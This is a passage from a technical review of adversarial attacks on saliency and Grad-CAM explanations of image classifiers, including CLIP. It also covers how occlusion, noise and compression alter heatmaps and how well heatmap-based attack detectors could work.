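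Randomly raising or lowering every image pixel by 8 also did a lot of damage by one measure, leaving fewer than 30% of the heatmap's 1,000 brightest pixels in the top 1,000 for all three methods. Yet the overall shape of the maps changed little. The distance the centre of mass moved was a better guide to what a person would notice, and the mass-centre attack produced the most visible changes. Low overlap between the brightest pixels is therefore weak evidence of a successful attack unless the experimenter also reports the overlap under noise.

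Ghorbani and colleagues partly blame the number of pixels. They take a model with one nonlinear step, $S=g(w\cdot x)$, in which pixel $i$ has the slope $w_i\,g'(w\cdot x)$. To first order, the perturbation $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ changes each slope by the fraction

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to grow with the number of pixels. But the fraction is the same for every pixel, so it cancels when the map is scaled to sum to one. This model explains how a map can become stronger or weaker, not how it can point somewhere else. For that, different units have to respond to different pixels, as in the earlier example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$.

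In the one-step model, the perturbation that most affects the explanation is also the one that most affects the prediction. In deeper networks, the two can differ. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between these perturbation directions for 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, and concluded that they can be orthogonal. An attacker can then change the heatmap a lot without changing the class score much.

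### Copying a chosen map

Dombrowski and colleagues go further by making one photograph produce the heatmap of another, so that a picture of a dog gets the explanation for a picture of a cat. In their main example, the heatmap spells out a sentence saying that it has been manipulated.

The attacker first computes the target map $h^t$, for instance from the cat photograph, and then changes the dog photograph $x$ by gradient descent to minimise

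$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h(x')-h^t\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the explanation method and $g$ is the network's full vector of class outputs. The first term penalises differences between the map and the target. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, penalises any change in the outputs, including those for unlikely classes. After each step, the algorithm clamps pixel values to the valid range. The loss does not limit the size of the perturbation, so Dombrowski and colleagues compared the final image with the original.

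Gradient descent on the first term requires the derivative of the map with respect to the pixels. A plain gradient map is already a derivative, so this is a second derivative, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. For example, a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)$ has a slope of 3 at both $x=0.5$ and $x=0.6$, so the optimiser has no direction in which to change $x$. If softplus with $\beta=1$ replaces ReLU, the slope rises from about 2.45 to 2.57 over the same interval, which gives the optimiser a direction. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore optimise the image on a softplus copy of the network and then test it on the original ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues use the same method.

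The main experiment attacked 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods, with VGG-16 as the classifier and a few thousand optimisation steps per image. Each target was the map of another randomly chosen photograph. Every image kept its class, and the median distance between the output vectors before and after the attack was on the order of 0.001 for every method. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets by structural similarity, Pearson correlation and squared error, and the manipulated photographs closely resembled the originals. Results were comparable for ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and on the CIFAR-10 dataset.

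The six methods were the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and pattern attribution. The last two use special rules to pass relevance scores back from the output to the pixels. Neither group tested Grad-CAM, so the claim that it can be attacked needs separate evidence. Later papers are sometimes unclear about this. Gu and colleagues, for example, list CAM and Grad-CAM among several explanation methods, then cite Ghorbani and colleagues as having shown that "these interpretability methods" can be attacked.

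### Direct attacks on CAM and Grad-CAM

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, attacked CAM itself. With $f_j$ for the logit of class $j$ and $y$ for the original class, their attack minimises

$$\lambda\,\max\Big\{\max_{j\ne y} f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta),\;0\Big\}-D(x,x+\delta)$$

The first term is zero as long as class $y$ has the highest logit and grows if another class overtakes it, so it penalises a change of class but doesn't forbid one. All their networks end in global average pooling and a linear layer, so the results also hold for Grad-CAM maps before the ReLU.

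Kendall's tau measures how similar the two maps are. For every pair of cells, it checks whether the same cell is brighter in both maps, then subtracts the share of pairs where the order differs from the share where it matches. The results below are averages over 200 test images from Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. The table also gives accuracy under a separate PGD attack that tries to change the predicted class. Adversarial training means training the network on images that an attack has altered.

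| Largest pixel change | Tau after map attack, normal training | Tau after map attack, adversarial training | Accuracy after class attack, normal training | Accuracy after class attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.851 | 0.975 | 7% | 45.5% |
| 4/255 | 0.761 | 0.947 | 3.5% | 23% |
| 8/255 | 0.673 | 0.884 | 4% | 7% |
| 10/255 | 0.619 | 0.858 | 3% | 5% |

A tau of 0.673 means that about 84% of cell pairs kept their order, so the heatmap changed far less than the pixel-level maps that Dombrowski and colleagues replaced completely. The class was much easier to disturb than the heatmap. With a change of 2/255 per pixel, PGD cut the normal network's accuracy from 77% to 7%, while the map attack reversed only about 7% of pairs.

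Tau can stay high despite a large change at the top of the ranking, though. A 7×7 map has 1,176 pairs of cells. If the brightest cell became the darkest and the rest kept their order, only 48 pairs would reverse, and tau would still be 0.92. A value of 0.67 therefore doesn't rule out a shift in the peak's location.

Boopathy and colleagues distorted the CAMs of a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, more severely, but with pixel changes that are easy to see. Tau fell to 0.366 when pixels could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.3 it fell to −0.085, so the new map was essentially unrelated to the old one.

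The traffic-sign attack by Gu and colleagues displaced 12 of the 15 brightest cells in one CAM, but it is weaker evidence than this more dramatic result suggests, because their version of the algorithm returns the intermediate image with the fewest surviving cells and does not check that the class is unchanged. The result also depends heavily on $k$, the number of cells counted. When they varied $k$ from 1 to 50, the attack needed a larger perturbation where the gap in brightness between cell $k$ and the next one was larger. If those two cells are nearly tied, a tiny perturbation can change the top-$k$ set without noticeably changing the heatmap.

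Grad-CAM's formula is differentiable, so an attacker can also target a particular heatmap. *SentiNet* (2018) reproduced a chosen heatmap by optimising a perturbation over the whole image.

Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested Grad-CAM by changing an image's colours, brightness and contrast rather than optimising individual pixels. The colour changes were hue shifts and multiplication of the red, green and blue channels by factors between 0.5 and 1.5. For each image, they searched a grid of such changes, discarded those that altered the predicted class, and kept the one whose Grad-CAM map was least similar to the original map. With MobileNet as the classifier, the average structural similarity between the two maps was 0.50 on CIFAR-100, 0.49 on CIFAR-10, 0.48 on a set of animal photographs and 0.43 on a set of outdoor photographs for fire detection. In a sample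 of 100 CIFAR-100 images, more than 45% scored below 0.5, both with MobileNet and with DenseNet-121, and some scored as low as 0.3.

Every altered image kept its class because the search rejects any that don't. The changes are visible. Most measured below 8 on the CIEDE2000 scale of colour difference, where 1 is roughly the smallest difference that people can see, and Riya and colleagues acknowledge that the altered images don't look identical to the originals. They had in mind federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and the central server never sees their images. An auditor who could see the images might well notice the odd colours.

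### An attack that needs no gradients

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, assume an attacker who cannot look inside the network at all, but can submit images and see the predictions and explanations. Their attack takes a single step and needs no optimisation:

1. Submit the image, say of a dog, and note the second most probable class, say "cat".
2. From a collection of cat images, take the one that the network classifies with the highest confidence, and request its explanation.
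3. Pick the pixel values with the highest positive scores in that explanation.
4. Blend those values into the dog image at the same positions, as $(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the cat image and $\alpha$ is between 0.03 and 0.15.

Pesce and colleagues tested plain gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference images, but not Grad-CAM. The classifiers were ResNet-18 and ViT-B16, a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches and combines information across them. They scored the attack by adding up the absolute differences between the old and new maps and dividing by the total of the old map. On this scale, the maps $P$ and $Q$ from the comparison of measures differ by 100%. Unless the maps are normalised first, doubling every value in a map would also score 100%, even though the highlighted regions would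 be the same.

The table shows how much the explanation changes at $\alpha=0.06$ when the attack inserts 1% or 10% of the positively scored values. The figures in brackets are for Gaussian noise with the same settings.

| Classifier and explanation | Change with 1% inserted (noise) | Change with 10% inserted (noise) | Average change in confidence with 10% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain gradient | 34.0% (30.3%) | 61.3% (52.2%) | 2.5 points |
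| ResNet-18, integrated gradients | 21.8% (25.1%) | 57.5% (54.2%) | 2.3 points |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 17.8% (21.8%) | 52.8% (49.9%) | 2.3 points |
| ViT-B16, plain gradient | 37.2% (16.6%) | 75.4% (40.7%) | 1.8 points |
| ViT-B16, integrated gradients | 23.8% (8.2%) | 62.4% (25.1%) | 2.6 points |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 45.4% (21.6%) | 109.3% (56.3%) | 2.4 points |

The attack clearly works better than noise on the transformer. On ResNet-18 it has only a small advantage, and for two of the three methods noise changed the maps more when the attack inserted few pixels. Most of the effect on ResNet-18 therefore seems to come from the maps already being unstable.

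Pesce and colleagues report the average change in the original class's confidence, not how many images kept their class. The average change was mostly below 5 percentage points and exceeded 10 only at high values of $\alpha$. They judged visibility by the structural similarity of the images and did not test it with human viewers. They chose the range of $\alpha$ so that the perturbations ran from undetectable to "quite visible".

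### Heatmaps from vision-language and audio models

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, a workshop paper by Babadi and Karimipour (2026), presents X-Shift, an attack on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP turns the whole image, each patch of the image and each piece of text into vectors, and it classifies the image by finding the label whose vector is most similar to the image's. The heatmap shows the similarity $s_i$ between each patch $i$ and a given text. Unlike Grad-CAM, it uses neither feature-map weights nor gradients.

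The attacker picks an irrelevant text, such as "ground" for a photograph of a bench. With $P$ patches in total, the main term of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{map}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\in \mathrm{top}\,K}s_i+\frac{\alpha}{P-K}\sum_{i\notin \mathrm{top}\,K}s_i$$

Minimising this term makes the $K$ patches most similar to "ground" even more similar to it, and the other patches less similar. Three further terms keep the whole image's label at "bench", push each patch to match "ground" better than any other label, and concentrate the heatmap in a few places. The algorithm also limits how many pixel values it changes.

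Babadi and Karimipour measured the intersection over union (IoU) of the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, so a lower number means a bigger change:

| Dataset | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.487 | 0.450 | 0.551 |
| MS-COCO | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.583 |
| Flickr30k | 0.841 | 0.867 | 0.727 |

When both sets contain the same number of patches, an IoU of 0.45 means that about 62% of the top patches stayed in the set. On Flickr30k, the figures mean that between 84% and 93% stayed. That is a modest change for an attack meant to redirect the map. The paper also defines the IoU for the map of the attacker's "target concept", which may not be the map for the predicted label.

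The largest change in any class probability was 0.004 on ImageNet and rounded to zero on the other two datasets. These small changes are weak evidence of a stable prediction, although Babadi and Karimipour interpret them that way. In their own comparison on two COCO photographs, ordinary FGSM and PGD attacks changed the predicted label even though the largest change in any probability was only 0.0014 to 0.0061. This is possibly because the softmax in their loss acts directly on similarities between −1 and 1. If the reported probabilities come from the same formula, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as labels, none of them could exceed about 0.0073, and a change of 0.004 would be large. Better evidence of stability is that X-Shift kept the label in both COCO examples, with no pixel value changed by more than 4/255.

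Another result casts doubt on what changes the map. Babadi and Karimipour also ran the attack without $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{map}}$, the term designed to change the map, keeping only the terms for the overall label and the patch labels. Their results table gives an IoU of 0.724 for this version, 0.786 for the full loss and 0.818 for $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{map}}$ alone. A lower IoU means a larger change, so the map changed most without $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{map}}$, although they state the opposite in the text. Two rows of the table may have been swapped.

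They call the setting "grey-box" because the attacker doesn't modify the model or use its training data. The attack still needs gradients with respect to the image, which in practice means having a copy of the model. A copy is easy to get for CLIP, whose weights are public, but harder for a private model. Perturbations made on one version of CLIP partly carried over to the others, with an IoU of 0.44 to 0.58 on the version under attack and 0.59 to 0.86 on the others. Score-CAM maps of the CLIP models also shifted in a few examples, but Babadi and Karimipour note that such methods tend to give diffuse maps for CLIP even on untouched images.

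Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, attacked Grad-CAM and LRP on detectors of AI-generated music. These detectors treat a recording as an image, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. The attack makes the new heatmap as different as possible from the old one, while penalising any change of class and any added sound that the original recording would not mask. On 100 recordings and three detectors, the altered audio had median scores of 3.77 to 4.43 on PESQ, a measure of sound quality with a maximum of 4.5, compared with about 2.8 for plain PGD. But Kitłowski and colleagues report the changes to the heatmaps only as rankings of detectors and attacks, which don't show how much any Grad-CAM map changed. Two of the detectors are transformers, for which Grad-CAM has no standard definition. *Grad-CAM for Vision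 Transformers* (2026) examined 175 papers that use it on such models and found that most do not fully explain how they adapted it.

### When a changed map may be correct

Ghorbani and colleagues raise the main objection to their own result. A plain gradient map shows how sensitive the class score is to each pixel of one particular image. The perturbed image has different sensitivities, and its map shows those correctly. On this view, the explanation method works correctly, and the fault lies with the network, whose sensitivities change so abruptly between the two images.

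The same argument applies to CAM, since a redrawn CAM reflects activations that really have moved. Activations can move without changing the output, as the earlier swap of two cells showed. A small perturbation can also move them, because ordinary adversarial examples are just as small and still change what the network responds to.

Some of the attacks are especially open to the objection. Pesce and colleagues paste faint features of a rival class into the image, and Riya and colleagues recolour the whole picture. If someone blends a cat's ear into the corner of a dog photograph and the heatmap highlights that corner, the heatmap may be correct.

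One reply is that the map is accurate but not useful. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. If two scans look identical and get the same diagnosis, their heatmaps shouldn't lead the doctor to biopsy different places. The doctor wants to know which tissue led to the diagnosis, and a map of sensitivities that hold only for one file's exact pixel values doesn't show that.

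Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments support a stronger reply. They recomputed the explanations of manipulated images with softplus in place of ReLU, and as they lowered $\beta$, the original map returned for all six methods. Averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the manipulated image had a similar effect. The planted map therefore described the network's behaviour only very close to the manipulated image, while its behaviour over a slightly wider neighbourhood still matched the original map. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network had switched to other evidence. The result isn't conclusive, because the softplus network differs slightly from the one that made the prediction, and the experiments covered only pixel-level maps.

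The results of Boopathy and colleagues favour the objectors' diagnosis. The researchers kept the explanation method and the attack the same and changed only how they trained the network. At 8/255, adversarial training raised tau from 0.673 to 0.884, and training that directly penalised changes in the CAM raised it to about 0.95. Much of the instability therefore comes from the network. But a fragile network's redrawn maps could be accurate or misleading, and neither tau nor any other score that compares one map with another, such as IoU or structural similarity, can distinguish the two.

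To tell whether the new heatmap is misleading or the evidence has moved, an experimenter has to alter regions of the perturbed image and measure the class score. For example, an attack might move the heatmap from a dog to the sky but leave the logit for "dog" at 10. The experimenter covers the sky with a grey square, then covers the dog instead with a square of the same size. If the logit falls to 9.8 with the sky covered and to 2 with the dog covered, the network still relies on the dog and the new map is misleading. If it falls to 4 with the sky covered and to 8 with the dog covered, the evidence has moved. Covering the sky also removes the perturbation there, so the experimenter should run a second test that only restores the sky's original pixels. If this lowers the logit, the perturbation in the sky was supporting the class.

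With CAM and Grad-CAM there is a third possibility, because a cell in the last layer receives input from a larger area than the block it colours. In the traffic-sign network of Gu and colleagues, each cell colours a block of 2×2 pixels, but with 3×3 filters it would take its input from 14×14 pixels. In much deeper networks, that area can cover most of the photograph. An attacker could then strengthen a cell that lies over the sky while the pixels that activate it are still on the dog. The heatmap would record the activations correctly, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the network was responding to the sky. Covering the dog with the grey square would reveal this too, because the bright cell over the sky would go dark.

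## What occlusion, noise and compression do to heatmaps

Covering part of an image changes its heatmap as well as its class score. Poor lighting, sensor noise and image compression can do the same, even though nobody has optimised them to do so. Anyone who treats an odd heatmap as a sign of attack needs to know how much these ordinary changes can alter it.

### What a heatmap should do when something is covered

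In the two-map example, the top-left cell has 75% of the evidence and the bottom-right cell has 25%. Suppose an object hides the top-left quarter of the picture, so that both feature maps drop to zero there:

$$A^1 = \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix}$$

The logit falls from 2 to 0.5. Against a single rival class with a logit of 0, the probability falls from 88% to 62%, so the predicted class stays the same. The heatmap's peak moves to the bottom-right cell, in the opposite corner, even though that cell contributes exactly what it did before. Normalisation hides the fact that its contribution is unchanged by giving the new peak the same red as the old one. The heatmap correctly stops highlighting the covered corner.

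Covering the top-right cell, which contributes nothing, changes neither the logit nor the map. In real photographs, covering something outside the highlighted region can have a larger effect. When Selvaraju and colleagues slid a mask over a picture of a cat and a dog, the score for "tiger cat" rose at some positions, possibly because the mask hid evidence for a competing class. Grad-CAM's ReLU removes negative cells, so the heatmap doesn't show these regions. Some classifiers also rely on the background, and their maps should change when it is removed.

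A distracting object can add evidence as well as hide it. If an object in the top-right corner raises the second feature map there to 3, the logit rises to 3.5 and the top-right cell of the heatmap becomes 1.5, equal to the top-left cell. The heatmap correctly highlights the object because it raised the logit, even if a person would say the object has nothing to do with the class.

In these examples, each cell responds only to its own quarter of the picture, but in deep networks an occluder can also change cells over the visible parts of an object. *Making Deep Heatmaps Robust to Partial Occlusions for 3D Object Pose Estimation* (2018) placed a striped triangle over part of an object in the input image of a network that estimates the object's position and orientation. The triangle affected more than 20% of the last feature map and more than 45% of the activations beyond the first fully connected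 layer.

### Grey masks, leaves and rubble

In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) separated two effects of occlusion, the loss of the hidden parts and the distraction caused by whatever covers them. They drew irregular masks over photographs of cars and filled the same masks with flat grey, vegetation or rubble. Each version hides the same parts of the car, so any difference between the heatmaps comes from the filling. The classifier was a vision transformer trained to distinguish 196 kinds of car, and the heatmaps came from EigenGrad-CAM, which combines Eigen-CAM with gradients.

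When grey masks covered part of the car, the highlights stayed mostly on the visible parts, but with vegetation or rubble they often moved onto the covering material. Gijzen and colleagues show this in example images but do not measure it, and they did not limit the images to those that kept their predicted class. Accuracy fell further with vegetation and rubble than with grey, so some of the displaced maps may be accurate explanations of wrong answers. Either way, a branch in front of a car can produce a bright spot away from the car without any attack.

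### Compression against attack in medical images

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, tested the same networks under ordinary image damage and a class-preserving attack. The images were photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, children's chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, and retinal scans in four classes. The study covered four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and ten explanation methods. Eight of the methods, including Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, ran on the convolutional networks. The other two, AttnLRP and LibraGrad, ran on the transformers. AttnLRP adapts LRP to transformers. LibraGrad corrects a transformer's gradients, which the researchers then passed to Grad-CAM++.

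The attack resembles the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues. It takes 100 steps and changes no pixel value by more than 2/255. Repetto and colleagues ran it on 100 random images per method. To test ordinary damage, they reduced the contrast, applied JPEG compression or added speckle (grainy noise) to every test image, whether or not this changed the predicted class.

They compared maps by structural similarity (SSIM), by straight-line distance, and by a new measure they call convolution density agreement. The new measure averages each map over windows of 3×3 pixels, scales it to sum to one, and computes

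$$\rho = 1-\mathrm{JSD}(D_a,D_b)$$

where the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The averaging is meant to forgive small shifts, but a single cell of a final-layer Grad-CAM map for ResNet50 covers 32×32 pixels, so a 3×3 window makes little difference. The measure can also be lenient about large shifts. For the maps $P$ and $Q$, whose peaks are in opposite corners, $\rho$ is 0.81 without the averaging step.

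The table gives the average SSIM between the Grad-CAM maps of clean and altered images, along with the networks' accuracy before and after JPEG compression.

| Images and network | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle | Accuracy, clean → JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet50 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 91% → 77% |
| Skin, DenseNet121 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 92% → 74% |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 91% → 73% |
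| Skin, ConvNeXt | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 93% → 83% |
| Chest, ResNet50 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 94% → 87% |
| Chest, DenseNet121 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 95% → 89% |
| Chest, VGG16 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 95% → 96% |
| Chest, ConvNeXt | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 94% → 81% |

The attack usually changed the heatmaps more than JPEG compression did, but for ConvNeXt on chest X-rays JPEG changed them more. Compression changed the heatmaps for retinal scans less, with an SSIM of 0.67 to 0.86 after JPEG and 0.49 to 0.60 after the attack.

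Some of the change after JPEG compression must come from images whose predicted class changed. The clearest comparison is VGG16 on chest X-rays, which misclassified about 5% of images before compression and 4% after. With only two classes, at most about 9% of images can have changed class. Even if all of those had an SSIM of 0, the rest would average only about 0.70, so compression noticeably altered Grad-CAM maps while the predicted class stayed the same.

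The effect also depends on the network. Lowering the contrast of the skin photographs left ConvNeXt's accuracy at 93% but reduced the SSIM of its maps to 0.60, compared with 0.92 for ResNet50. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, found that EfficientNet's maps were the least stable under image corruption.

### How far to trust the ranking of methods

On convolutional networks, Repetto and colleagues rank SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, as the most robust method overall. Grad-CAM++ had the highest SSIM and $\rho$ under ordinary damage but was weaker against the attack. For ResNet50 on skin photographs, its SSIM was 0.78 after JPEG compression and 0.53 after the attack. On transformers, AttnLRP withstood the attack best, while LibraGrad usually had the higher $\rho$ under ordinary damage.

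SmoothGrad may rank first partly because of its own randomness. For ResNet50 on skin photographs, its SSIM was 0.62 after the attack and after the contrast change, and 0.61 after JPEG compression and after speckle noise. These scores are surprisingly similar for such different changes. SmoothGrad adds random noise, so two runs on the same unaltered image can give different maps, and this could account for most of the measured change. Running the method twice on clean images would show how much the maps differ from the added noise alone.

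The attack may also have been too weak against some methods. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps are built from gradients, and earlier attacks on such maps needed a softplus copy of the network to give the optimiser a gradient to follow. Repetto and colleagues describe no such step. On chest X-rays, the plain gradient maps of the three ReLU networks had almost the same $\rho$ after the attack (0.76, 0.75 and 0.70) as after JPEG (0.76, 0.74 and 0.69). For ConvNeXt, which uses a smooth function instead of ReLU, $\rho$ was 0.49 after the attack and 0.70 after JPEG. One would expect this pattern if the attack worked properly only on ConvNeXt. The Grad-CAM figures are more reliable, because Grad-CAM uses activations, which do give the optimiser a gradient to follow.

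*CF-CAM* (2025) likewise found Grad-CAM less stable under noise than Grad-CAM++. The paper's new method was the most stable, but the paper's description does not make clear whether the noise was in the images or in the gradients.

### Chest X-rays and everyday photographs

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, define a robust map as one that stays consistent under random changes that don't affect the prediction. Their experiment, however, tested attacks with optimised perturbations, so it can't serve as a baseline for ordinary noise. They trained ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 to recognise five findings on chest X-rays, then altered 202 test images to pull the heatmaps towards a square in the top-right corner. The networks' AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, stayed at 0.88. Grad-CAM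 was the hardest to steer, with an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.65 between the new map and the target, compared with at least 0.82 for the six other methods.

They also did the reverse, changing the predictions while keeping the maps similar. The AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.01, while the average SSIM between old and new maps stayed at 0.76 or higher. When they gave a commercial prototype images perturbed using their own networks, its AUC fell by 8.6% and its maps barely changed.

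Two radiologists then tried to pick out the perturbed X-ray in each of 270 pairs of original and perturbed images. One was right 63 times and the other 121 times. Zhang, Chao and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to spot, but guessing would give about 135 correct answers, and 63 is far too low to be chance. Either the radiologists could decline to answer, or one of them saw a difference and usually picked the wrong image, which would mean the perturbations were visible.

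In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tětková and Hansen (2023) tested ordinary changes to ImageNet photographs. A map should stay the same when the brightness, hue or saturation changes. If the photograph is rotated, shifted or resized, the map should change in the same way, so they compared the new map with a transformed copy of the old one. They chose the range of each change so that the average probability of the correct class fell by at least 10% at one end. They divided a stability score for the map by the same kind of score for the probability, so a result below 1 means the map was less stable than the prediction.

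For ResNet50, plain gradient maps scored 0.47 for brightness and 0.13 for rotation. Guided backpropagation scored 1.01 and 0.82, and the most stable version of LRP scored 0.92 and 0.80. Training the network on more heavily altered photographs made little difference. Tětková and Hansen did not test Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation's high scores are a warning against judging maps by stability alone. Earlier work had found that this method partly reconstructs the image and depends little on the network, so its maps can be stable without explaining anything.

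Random noise also changes the gradient maps of ordinary networks more than those of adversarially robust ones. In *SAM* (2020), the rank correlation between maps before and after adding noise was about 36 times as high for robust classifiers. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the average for ordinary classifiers must have been below 0.03.

### Why deletion tests are hard to read

A common check on a heatmap is to cover the image pixels it highlights most and see how far the class score falls. *Region-CAM* (2025), for example, treats a larger fall as evidence that its maps are better than Grad-CAM's. But a photograph with black or grey holes is unlike anything in the training data. As *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) notes, the fall may come from the replacement values rather than the loss of evidence.

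ROAR (remove and retrain) deals with this by deleting the highlighted pixels from the training images too, then training a new network on the altered images. Because this network was trained on images with missing pixels, a fall in its accuracy is better evidence that the deleted pixels were informative. But it is a different network from the one that produced the heatmaps, and retraining does not help an auditor who has only one suspicious image.

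Insertion and deletion tests are based on the same idea but can contradict each other. An insertion test starts with an image stripped of its content and restores the highlighted pixels first, so a high average score is good. A deletion test removes the highlighted pixels first, so a low average score is good. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) ran both on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50. Among 11 methods, Grad-CAM was the best on insertion, at 0.630, and the worst on deletion, at 0.165. Grad-CAM may do well on insertion because restoring one of its large blobs brings back a recognisable piece of the object, while pixel-level methods may do better on deletion because removing scattered pixels damages texture all over the image.

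A simple control is to cover random areas as well and count only the extra fall in the score. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) applied this control to bird classifiers that first score named features, such as wing colour, and then use those scores to choose a species. In one model, covering the relevant body part lowered the feature's score by 0.437, 0.355 more than random masks did. In another, the score fell by 0.034, only 0.017 more than with random masks, so masking itself caused half of the fall.

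The control also needs to include other parts of the object. When the network in the first model had learned from features labelled only by species, covering the bird's head lowered feature scores by 0.755, while covering other parts lowered them by 0.135. Scores that were supposed to describe something else often depended on the head. The earlier test with grey squares over the dog and the sky likewise needs squares of equal size in several other places, some of them on the dog.

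### How much change is suspicious

The averages and spreads that Repetto and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how well a detector could work. Suppose the detector compares an image's Grad-CAM map with that of the clean original and raises an alarm when the SSIM falls below a threshold. Suppose also that the SSIM values follow a bell curve, and that the threshold is set to give false alarms on 5% of harmlessly altered images.

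| Images and network | Harmless change | Attack SSIM (standard deviation) | Harmless SSIM (standard deviation) | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet50 | Lower contrast | 0.53 (0.22) | 0.92 (0.08) | about 88% |
| Retina, ResNet50 | JPEG | 0.53 (0.22) | 0.86 (0.10) | about 77% |
| Skin, ResNet50 | JPEG | 0.53 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.18) | about 30% |
| Chest, ConvNeXt | JPEG | 0.65 (0.28) | 0.43 (0.27) | almost none |

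A threshold that works for one network and one source of images can therefore be useless for another. The JPEG compression in this study was harsh enough to lower ResNet50's accuracy on skin photographs by 14 percentage points, and gentler compression should make attacks easier to detect. But a detector in real use rarely has the clean original. It has to compare the map it receives with maps of other images, which differ for many more reasons than compression. An attacker who knows the threshold can also stop before the map changes more than it would under compression.

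## Ordinary adversarial examples and the detectors that look for their heatmaps

The maker of an ordinary adversarial example only wants to change the predicted class, and any effect on the heatmap is accidental. If the heatmap changed often enough, a defender could spot attacks by looking for odd heatmaps. In the first test of Grad-CAM on an adversarial example, the maps barely changed, which seemed to rule this out.

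### The airliner test

Selvaraju and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability of more than 99.99%. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to $1.1\times10^{-20}$ and that of "tiger cat" from between 0.1 and 0.2 to $6.5\times10^{-17}$, but the Grad-CAM maps for these two classes still highlighted the dog and the cat. The researchers took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

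The tiny probabilities make the result look more impressive than it is. Grad-CAM works from logits, and softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities. A probability of $1.1\times10^{-20}$ means that the logit for "boxer" was about 46 below the logit for "airliner". An attack can create that gap by raising the airliner logit alone.

Suppose the class in the two-map example is "dog", with a logit of 2, and we add a third feature map with a weight of 40 for "airliner" and 0 for every other class. If an attack raises one cell of this map from 0 to 4.8, the map's mean rises to 1.2 and the airliner logit to 48. The probability of "dog" drops to about $10^{-20}$, but its logit and heatmap don't change.

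In the real photograph, the attack must have changed the animals' logits as well. "Boxer" began at least twice as likely as "tiger cat" and ended about 6,000 times less likely, so the difference between their logits shifted by more than 9. But if every activation behind the dog map fell to a tenth of its value, the map would still look the same after normalisation.

The choice of which class to map is a bigger problem. Someone who submits the altered photograph gets the answer "airliner" and would naturally ask for the airliner map. Only a person who already knew the picture showed a dog and a cat would ask for the dog and cat maps. A later version of the figure adds maps for "airliner" and "space shuttle", but the claim, by then softened to "fairly robust", is still based on the maps for the animals.

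The perturbation was also aimed only at the class, so it can't show how well Grad-CAM withstands attacks that target the map, such as those of Boopathy and colleagues on CAM. Even for ordinary attacks, a single photograph is weak evidence. Muhammad and Yeasin perturbed two photographs with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that moves an image into another class, and found that VGG-16's Grad-CAM maps did change. The maps from their own method, Eigen-CAM, stayed on the objects, as one might expect from a method that ignores the class score.

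### How far FGSM moves the maps

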